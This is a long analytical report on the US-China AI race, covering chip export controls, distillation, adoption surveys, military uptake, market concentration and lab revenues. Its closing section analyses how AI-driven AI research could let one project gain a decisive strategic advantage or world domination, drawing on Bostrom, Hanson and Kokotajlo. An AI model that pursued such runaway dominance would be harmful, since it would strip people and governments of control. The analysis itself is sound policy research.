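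Chinese memory production is growing, but by 2028 Huawei will also be limited by how many transistors fit into a given area of a chip. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese manufacturers can fit only half as many as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips, linking more of them together and eventually stacking circuits. Its first AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to have its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

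Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects the Inner Mongolia site to have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

China's big state chip programmes began years before the export controls, so they would probably exist without them. This weakens some people's worry that the controls will backfire by pushing China to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected. But the controls do give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips even though Nvidia's are better. If the controls eventually fail, it will more likely be in the 2030s than earlier, which is too late to matter for those who expect AI to transform warfare or the economy by 2028.

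### Keeping the best models back

American companies could also lengthen the lag by making their models harder to learn from. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts with unusually heavy use, sharing information about suspects and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers would make stolen data less useful, but a company that wrongly suspected an ordinary customer would be selling that customer worse answers without saying so.

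Withholding a model from sale is the surest way to stop distillation. Chinese developers can hardly distil Mythos Preview if only vetted organisations can use it. But Moonshot allegedly distilled Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and an AI company can't withhold all its good models without giving up the revenue that pays for the next ones. The company is more likely to use a new model in-house for some months before selling it. That would delay distillers and lengthen the real American lead, even if the measured lag between public models stayed the same.

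China could restrict exports as well. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing or selling their best models abroad, foreign users, including the American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models, would lose access to them. The restrictions would have little effect on the lag. American developers could learn less from Chinese research, but they need it less than Chinese developers need American research.

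### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

People who follow the competition closely disagree about whether China is catching up. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has said the truth "may be that the gap" between the two countries "is actually widening". Other Chinese executives say a shortage of compute is holding them back. They have some interest in saying so, since it helps them ask for chips and state support, but calling their own models inferior doesn't help them win customers.

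In July 2026 many commentators thought the US lead was shrinking. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap to weeks, and Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Both articles appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose models Chow credits. Four days after the first article, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% in hacking tests by the British and American governments, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

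Percentages can also make a long lag look short. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Within weeks, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best American models and described this as the usual gap. In CAISI's tests, the model scored 5 points below GPT-5.5 on advanced science problems (74% to 79%) but 39 points below it on difficult hacking challenges (32% to 71%).

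Both sides of the argument may be partly right, because a month of lag now means a larger gap in ability, as it does for open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag is 3.5 points at 6 points a year and about 8 points at 14.

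Epoch AI thinks the lag has been fairly steady because the gap in total compute has changed little so far. It thinks this gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, since American companies are building data centres that Chinese companies can't match. Chinese developers are constrained by money as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

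### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper describes how the competition might look in 2028. In the first scenario, the United States stops smuggling, closes the offshore loophole and suppresses distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China doesn't have models comparable to that year's best American ones until 2029 or 2030. More countries side with the United States because its technology is better, which gives American companies a larger market and Washington more influence over the rules.

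In the second scenario, the United States does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them in its factories, army and hacking units faster than its rivals do. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world, and American companies may release models with less testing because they feel pressured.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It competes with the companies that would lose chips and training data, and in its paper it asks the government to act against them. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and the formula can be used to check it roughly. The table starts from a seven-month lag and is calculated on the assumption that American budgets grow fivefold a year, smuggling supplies a third of China's compute, and distillation makes compute go three times as far.

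| Change | Lag if algorithms improve 3× a year | Lag if they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| No smuggled chips | 9 months | 8 months |
| No distillation | 12 months | 10 months |
| Neither | 14 months | 12 months |
| Chinese compute grows only 2.5× a year for two years | 18 months | 14 months |
| All three | 27 months | 19 months |

The lower half of Anthropic's range therefore looks achievable, but ending both smuggling and distillation completely would barely reach it, and no government is likely to end either completely. A lead close to two years would also require Chinese compute to grow much more slowly than American compute. That could happen even without new laws if Huawei remains short of memory. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. That is close to the current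 gap and by itself implies a lag of only 7 to 11 months.

None of these figures allows for AI speeding up AI research, which Anthropic expects to widen the lead and which could make the formula useless. They also compare only how capable the models are, not how much each country can use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but by Epoch AI's index they didn't. Its main argument was that the United States would keep an advantage even if Chinese models caught up, because it had far more chips to run models on. If both countries had equally good models and used their chips equally well, 72% of the world's compute could run about seven AI workers for every one that 10% could run.

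## How fast people, firms and armed forces take up AI

A country that can run seven times as many AI workers as its rival gains little if its companies and ministries have no work ready for them. So far, people have been quick to try AI but much slower to give it a large share of their work.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products, or about one in seven people. OpenAI can offer most of these users a new model on the day it comes out.

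### How much work people give to AI

Since 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly surveyed American adults under 65 about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The first two rows below come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the others from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| United States | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 |
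|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Workers estimated their own savings, so the last row is approximate. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes per worker, up from 38 minutes in 2024. That average includes the majority who hadn't used AI for work that week.

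Most of the growth came from more people using AI, rather than from each person using it more. If weekly users did all the AI-assisted work, AI helped with about 16% of their working hours in 2026, up from 15% in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* similarly finds that nearly 90% of users use AI weekly, but only a quarter use it daily.

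Other surveys found different levels of use. A Gallup poll in February 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, found that half of employees used AI at work, but only 28% used it at least weekly. The Stanford lab also lists a survey in which use at work has fallen.

Companies have taken up AI more cautiously than their staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, had AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, around the end of 2025. Of the firms that used AI, 57% had it in three functions or fewer, and about 2% had cut jobs because of it. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% used AI.

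### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. It starts from data collected by its own software and adjusts for internet access and the devices people own. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the world figure at 17.8%. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026 that the figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, when the United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. The United States, which has most of the best models, came 21st with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

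That American figure is about half the 62% in the survey above. Microsoft may be missing many users, or people who rarely use AI may count themselves as users in surveys. Microsoft's comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than its estimates for individual countries.

Microsoft also describes a widening gap in AI usage between the Global North and South, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But usage grew by about a quarter in both, from 22.9% to 28.8% in the North and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the South. When adoption follows an S-curve, the gap in percentage points usually widens early on, even if the later adopters eventually catch up. The South's bigger obstacle is that a third of its people have no internet access and more than half lack basic digital skills.

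A better model can speed up adoption by itself. South Korea's share rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% by mid-2026, and Microsoft thinks this is partly because the models got better at Korean.

Anthropic's Economic Index, based on conversations with Claude, shows a similar pattern. The United States accounted for the most use in 2025, but Israel, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand used it most per person (Waters, 2025, *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Trends Across Countries, Industries*). Anthropic found in November 2025 that India came second in total use, with 5.8%, though it has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people. Anthropic also found that users who write more sophisticated prompts get more sophisticated answers. It infers that better-educated countries may gain more from AI even at the same rate of adoption.

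### The argument that adoption will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says this happens in four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt.

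Something different slows each stage. Researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas, and a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. Users need time to learn, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The last stage, reorganizing work around the technology, can be the slowest. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around a separate motor for each machine.

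Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, including who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail outside the laboratory, which is one reason for caution. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

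In their view, faster technical progress wouldn't remove these limits, because most of them, such as liability for a patient's death, lie outside the technology.

### The reply that the boldest users set the pace

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that *AI as Normal Technology* looks at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

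The AI Futures Project argues that AI is unusually easy to adopt because people can use it much as they would use an assistant. Hours of use may also be a poor measure of AI's importance, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Above all, the project thinks three groups matter far more than the average firm: governments, armed forces, and AI companies, which can use their models to speed up their own research.

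Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. Many others used it for tasks like transcribing notes.

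### What the 2026 data support

For most of the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor have been closer to the truth. Bick and colleagues' survey found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Fewer than 3% of tasks, though, are ones where at least half of the people who do them use AI. Use is lowest in hands-on jobs such as caring for animals, because AI works on screens. It is also lower than predicted in some desk jobs that call for caution, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of which jobs suit the technology predicts 61%. Equitable Growth points to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes.

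Companies don't expect a rapid rise in AI adoption. In a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

Adoption in office work may still take less time than "decades" suggests. The share of working hours in which AI helps has grown by roughly 28% a year, and at that rate it would reach half of all hours in about 2034. But this projection extends less than two years of data a long way, and using AI to help with an hour of work is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it.

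The AI Futures Project is right that some influential people adopt AI much faster. About 87% of computer research scientists, 85% of information security analysts and 80% of chief executives use it at work. Programmers already do more with AI than ask a chatbot for help. By Microsoft's count, those on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted 83,000 changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

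The fast adoption of AI in software also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. A programmer can test new code by running it, and mistakes are usually easy to undo. Where mistakes are harmful or hard to spot, adoption has been slow even among people with the same models.

None of this shows whether a far more capable AI could remove the obstacles itself, for example by redesigning a company's procedures or persuading a regulator to approve them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to do so within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, but they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

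### Ding's theory of how technology makes states powerful

Slow adoption also affects the balance of power between states. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a state gains lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than by inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it. Such technologies, like electricity or computing, are ones that many industries can use and keep improving. To spread one, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

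In one of Ding's cases, the period from 1870 to 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, even though Germany led in chemistry, made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had universities that were ahead of American ones in science. Ding argues that this happened because American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so a method that worked in one factory was easier to use in the next.

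If AI follows this pattern, America's 21st place in usage should worry the US government more than a Chinese model that trails by a few months. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concludes that leading in models and infrastructure doesn't by itself bring wide use. But the ranking is a poor test of Ding's theory, because it counts a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. China isn't in the top 25, and Microsoft may have too little data on Chinese apps to rank it correctly.

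The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, which makes it hard to tell how much of its rise came from spreading technology. A more serious objection is that a narrow lead can bring military power without transforming the economy. When the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrates in the First World War, Germany's chemical industry made the nitrates for explosives from air, using a process that had been in industrial use for only a year. Without this industry, Germany would have struggled to keep fighting for four years. An AI model that can hack could be similarly useful to a state whose factories barely use AI.

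### Why armies take years to absorb a technology

Most military technologies are harder to absorb than a new source of nitrates. Britain first used tanks in battle in September 1916, and Germany first used its own in March 1918. This 18-month lead didn't win the war for Britain on its own, because early tanks broke down often and commanders were still learning how to use them.

In May 1940 France and Britain together had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. It had put its tanks into armoured divisions with radios and motorised infantry, trained them to move fast and supported them from the air. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that a new way of fighting spreads slowly when it costs a lot or forces an army to reorganise, and tank warfare did both.

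Armies have to do similar work to adopt AI. They have to connect a model to their sensors and secret networks, test it under jamming and deception, decide who is responsible for its errors, and retrain their officers. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video and had the first software in the field by December. In February 2024, almost seven years after the project began, Bloomberg reported that American forces were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

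Suppose one state gets a model seven months before its rival but needs three years to build it into its forces. If the rival also needs three years, it will be ready seven months after the leader, but if it needs only two, it will be ready five months before. A one-year difference in how quickly two armies absorb AI can therefore cancel out the whole American lead in building models.

The AI Futures Project cites $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies as a sign of how soon the military will use AI. The contracts show interest, but they total about a thousandth of the department's yearly budget, and signing a contract is easier than putting AI to use.

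A lead in AI models could matter more once an army has reorganised to use them. If its drones and command systems can accept a new model as a software update, it might install one within weeks and gain an advantage over a rival with equally modern systems but an older model. A lead could matter sooner in hacking and intelligence analysis, which need little reorganisation because the people who do them already work on computers.

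### Who gains when adoption is slow and uneven

Slow adoption limits what a leader can do with a short lead. If a country needs ten years to reorganise its economy around a new level of AI, a rival seven months behind will have comparable models for all but the first seven months of that time. The rival can also copy the reorganisation and avoid the first country's mistakes. The same limit applies to a company that hopes to use its AI to take over other industries, since its competitors can buy or download similar AI while it is still learning how those industries work.

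But adoption is also uneven, which tends to help those who are already strong. The largest firms in finance, information and professional services are about three times as likely to use AI as the average firm. They can pay for the software engineers, the lawyers and the failed experiments. Early use may also lead to wider use. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people doing similar work.

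The safety limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hold back careful users most. Unlike a ransomware gang, a hospital has to worry about malpractice suits. A secret police force can accept many false accusations from a model that reads everyone's messages, but a court using AI to judge the same people would have to explain each mistake. A government at war may decide that an unreliable weapon is better than none, and its enemy may then feel pressure to drop its own safeguards.

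Narayanan wants governments to respond by spreading AI more widely, through training, open data and better digital records. He warns that many proposals for containing very powerful AI would concentrate power in companies and the state. His advice to spread AI fits the evidence on adoption, provided the help reaches slow adopters. A general subsidy for AI would go mostly to the banks and software companies that already use it, and a town council or a public defender's office would still lack the staff to use it.

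## Who leads the market for AI models and who earns the revenue

Nearly all banks, software companies and town councils that use AI rent or download models that someone else built. According to studies of prices and usage, the leading model changes every few months, so no developer should have power over these customers for long. But a few companies earn most of the revenue, and investors have valued the largest of them as if they will keep their position for decades.

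### Eight developers on the "economic frontier"

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* measures competition using an "economic frontier", the best performance a customer can get at each price. Suppose three models score 90, 60 and 55 on a test and cost $10, $1 and $2 per million tokens. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't because the second scores higher and costs less.

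The brief uses scores and prices from Artificial Analysis and finds that the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. They are a mix of technology giants and specialised newcomers. The great majority of leading models are American or Chinese. A developer typically keeps its place for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year.

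A company can be on the economic frontier because it sells the best very cheap model, so the eight developers there are not all competing to have the best model overall. A developer can also lose its place when a competitor cuts prices, even if nobody has matched its technology. The measure is therefore a better guide to customers' choices than to how many companies could build the most capable model.

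### What customers choose

The OECD draws on *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies both the models on sale and the ones customers use. Its main source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and the number of tokens it processes, which gave the researchers daily data for 2025. The paper also uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, of the models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025.

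Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50% early in the year, before Google overtook it with just over 40%. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February.

At any one time, though, a few companies had most of the usage. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index,

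HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is each company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000 on OpenRouter, about the same as two or three equal companies. Translation scored almost 8,000, as it would if one company had 89% of the market and another had 11%.

Companies also lose their lead less often than models do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

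The Azure records suggest that most businesses rely mainly on one model. Slightly more than half used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several did over 90% of their work with one of them. OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch models, since the service is designed to make switching easy and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its market shares as global market shares.

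### Where the money goes

OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of the revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated in an interview (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*) that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. A smooth curve through the two companies' annualized figures suggests they earned about $36 billion in that year, or a third of the total. That share is rough, partly because Azhar's total includes products such as the programming tool Cursor, whose makers buy models themselves.

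The lead in revenue has shifted too, from OpenAI to Anthropic. In August 2025 OpenAI had annualized revenue of $13 billion and Anthropic just over $5 billion. A year later Anthropic was ahead, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that it took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that attributes the slowdown to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently, so the exact gap is uncertain.

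Both companies spend more than they earn. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, about 13 times its annualized revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing.

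Much of this money goes to an even more concentrated group of suppliers. The OECD brief reports that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips, the main type used for AI. Those shares are three years old, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have worked on their own chips, but they are also the three big cloud companies. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers could match, however good their algorithms.

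Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their spring 2026 valuations ($852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic). If investors want a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, they need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years. If investors want 10% and the companies keep 40%, they need $733 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year. A lead of a few months can't justify these valuations unless something else keeps customers paying.

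### Why market power can outlast a technical lead

When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI's models, sold directly or through Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might end up with one or a few dominant companies, as the markets for many online platforms had.

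Their main reason is that a developer must pay for training before it has any customers, while each additional customer costs little to serve. The market's total profit before training costs therefore limits how many frontier developers it can support. If that profit is $60 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year, the market can support six companies. If the profit then doubles while the cost triples, it can support only four.

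So far, revenue has grown about as fast as costs. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025, while the cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If revenue went flat across the industry, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, and training costs kept growing, some developers would soon have to drop out. A few already did in 2024. The start-up Inflection, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft, which also paid $650 million in a licensing deal. But xAI built one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money can still enter the market.

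Customers' reluctance to switch also protects the leaders. A company that has tested its software with one model, trained its staff to use it and negotiated a contract may not switch to another that scores slightly better. Korinek and Vipra think this inertia makes it much harder for a competitor to win users. They worry less about network effects and data from usage, which helped online platforms become dominant. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Usage gives a developer more training data, but this isn't the main source of better models, and if extra data soon stops helping the leader, a follower can benefit more from it.

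Owning the products people already use may be a stronger advantage. Google can put its model into Gmail and Microsoft can put one into Office, so their customers may never choose a model. These companies can keep their users with a model that is adequate but not the best.

A developer can also share part of its lead with favoured customers by giving them early access to a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 for Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, and the OECD brief raises the same concern about Anthropic's selective release of Mythos. A bank that gets a model three months before its rivals might win business that it keeps after they catch up.

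Finally, leaders can keep their prices steady by replacing old models with new ones at similar prices. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The price of any given ability falls quickly, but customers who always use the newest model pay about as much per token as before.

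Many customers don't want the newest model. In December 2025, at least 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a quality index where the best scored over 0.7. Programmers used the strongest models on average and translators the weakest. The leaders therefore have more pricing power in work where a small improvement is worth a lot than in work where an older or free model will do.

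### How open-weight models hold prices down

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. At least ten companies were competing to host each of the 14 most widely offered open-weight models. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI and others released popular closed models.

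Open-weight models' share of spending is far smaller than their share of tokens. If a closed model costs $1 for some amount of text and an open-weight model costs 10 cents, open-weight models with a quarter of the tokens bring in only about 3% of the money. They could still affect the market more than their share of spending suggests, since a closed developer may keep its prices down to stop customers from leaving.

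Customers seem to care more about price when choosing between hosts of the same model than when choosing between models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage across different models. But better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, which hides some of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model, a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more usage. OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so customers themselves may be less sensitive to price than this figure implies. Still, the contrast suggests that closed developers can charge more mainly because customers don't see open-weight models as equivalent, regardless of benchmark scores.

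More customers may now be choosing open-weight models. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. They also described a growing fear among investors that models would become a commodity, distinguished only by price.

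Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this competition depends partly on American companies being allowed to use them. China can't take back weights that a company has already downloaded, but the US government could ban their use. American customers would then have to rely on American open-weight models. In early December 2026, the best of these was about three months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese open-weight model. Customers would wait that much longer for a free alternative to each new closed model, and closed developers could charge them more in the meantime.

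### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the first section, spends $3 billion on a new model. Customers pay Alder $500 million a month more than the model costs to run, until a competitor offers an equally good model at close to cost. The table shows Alder's total profit if every customer leaves as soon as the competitor does this, and if only 10% of the remaining customers leave each month.

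| Months until the cheaper equivalent arrives | Profit if all customers leave at once | Profit if 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 6 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| 9 | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |

In the last column, Alder earns $450 million in the first month after the cheaper model arrives, $405 million in the second and so on, for a total of $4.5 billion. Alder earns as much from its customers being slow to switch as it would from nine more months of technical lead. A competitor that makes switching easier could therefore hurt Alder more than one that catches up three months sooner.

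If the next model costs $9 billion and everything else stays the same, Alder loses $1.5 billion even with a six-month lead and customers who are slow to switch. With every generation, it has to find more customers or customers willing to pay more. A real developer may have less time to adjust than Alder. Peterson cites reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, while Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of its infrastructure obligations whether or not it used the capacity.

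Short leads make it hard for one company to charge monopoly prices for long, but they don't open the market to everyone. The most likely result is a few rich developers who take turns in the lead and, between releases, rely on customers being slow to switch. Nvidia and the cloud companies are in a safer position because they get paid whichever developer leads, as long as the developers can pay their bills.

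## When AI does AI research and a short lead could become permanent

If AI improves at a similar speed for every developer, a lead of a few months is too short to protect a company's prices for long. But if AI models do most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers, and its lead could grow by itself.

### Bostrom's argument and Hanson's reply

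Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of this argument. Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human the "takeoff". If the takeoff lasts decades, a project that starts a few months early will have close rivals throughout. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. It would then be the only project with superintelligent AI for a while, and might use that time to stop anyone else from catching up. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for complete world domination. If the takeoff lasts months or years, the first project might or might not gain such an advantage.

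Any lead longer than the takeoff is enough for this, so the leader doesn't need an unusually long head start. Bostrom also expects rivals' ideas to matter less as the takeoff goes on, because beyond a certain point the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull ahead like this. He thinks technologies improve through many small advances by many groups, which leak or get sold. To dominate, a project would have to improve faster on its own than all its rivals combined.

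AI's history so far fits Hanson's view, since rivals have matched every major breakthrough within months. But Hanson was mainly arguing against the idea that a small team could overtake the world, and a few large companies now do most frontier research. If one company does a quarter of that research, it only has to triple its speed to match all the others combined.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a leader could win even if progress is gradual and spread over many projects. He draws an analogy with history, in which a country with technology about thirty years ahead of its rivals' could often dominate them. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough. Kokotajlo accepts that the argument fails if ideas also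 leak ten times faster. His disagreement with Hanson is therefore largely about whether leaks would speed up as much as research.

### How a speed-up stretches a four-month lead

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and both progress at today's pace. If the leader's research then speeds up tenfold, the leader will make forty months' worth of progress (about the time between GPT-4 and Kimi K3) in the four months the follower takes to reach the leader's old level.

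If the leader works at *s* times today's pace and the follower at *f* times, the gap after *t* months is

gap = 4 + (*s* − *f*) · *t*

The table gives the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| What happens | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 4 | 4 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold and the follower never does | 40 | 112 |
| The follower also speeds up tenfold, but four months later | 40 | 40 |
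| Both speed up tenfold at once | 4 | 4 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold for only four months, and the follower does the same four months later | 40 | 4 |
| The leader speeds up twofold and the follower never does | 8 | 16 |

If the follower speeds up tenfold four months after the leader does, it stays behind by what would have been forty months of progress at the old pace. It is still only four months behind on the calendar, because it now makes that much progress in four months. If both speed up at once, the follower needs just 12 days to reach the leader's current level. The lag in calendar time can therefore stay the same, or even shrink, while the leader's advantage in ability grows.

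The leader may not manage a tenfold speed-up. AI can write code very quickly, but researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. If experiments take up a share *w* of the time and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

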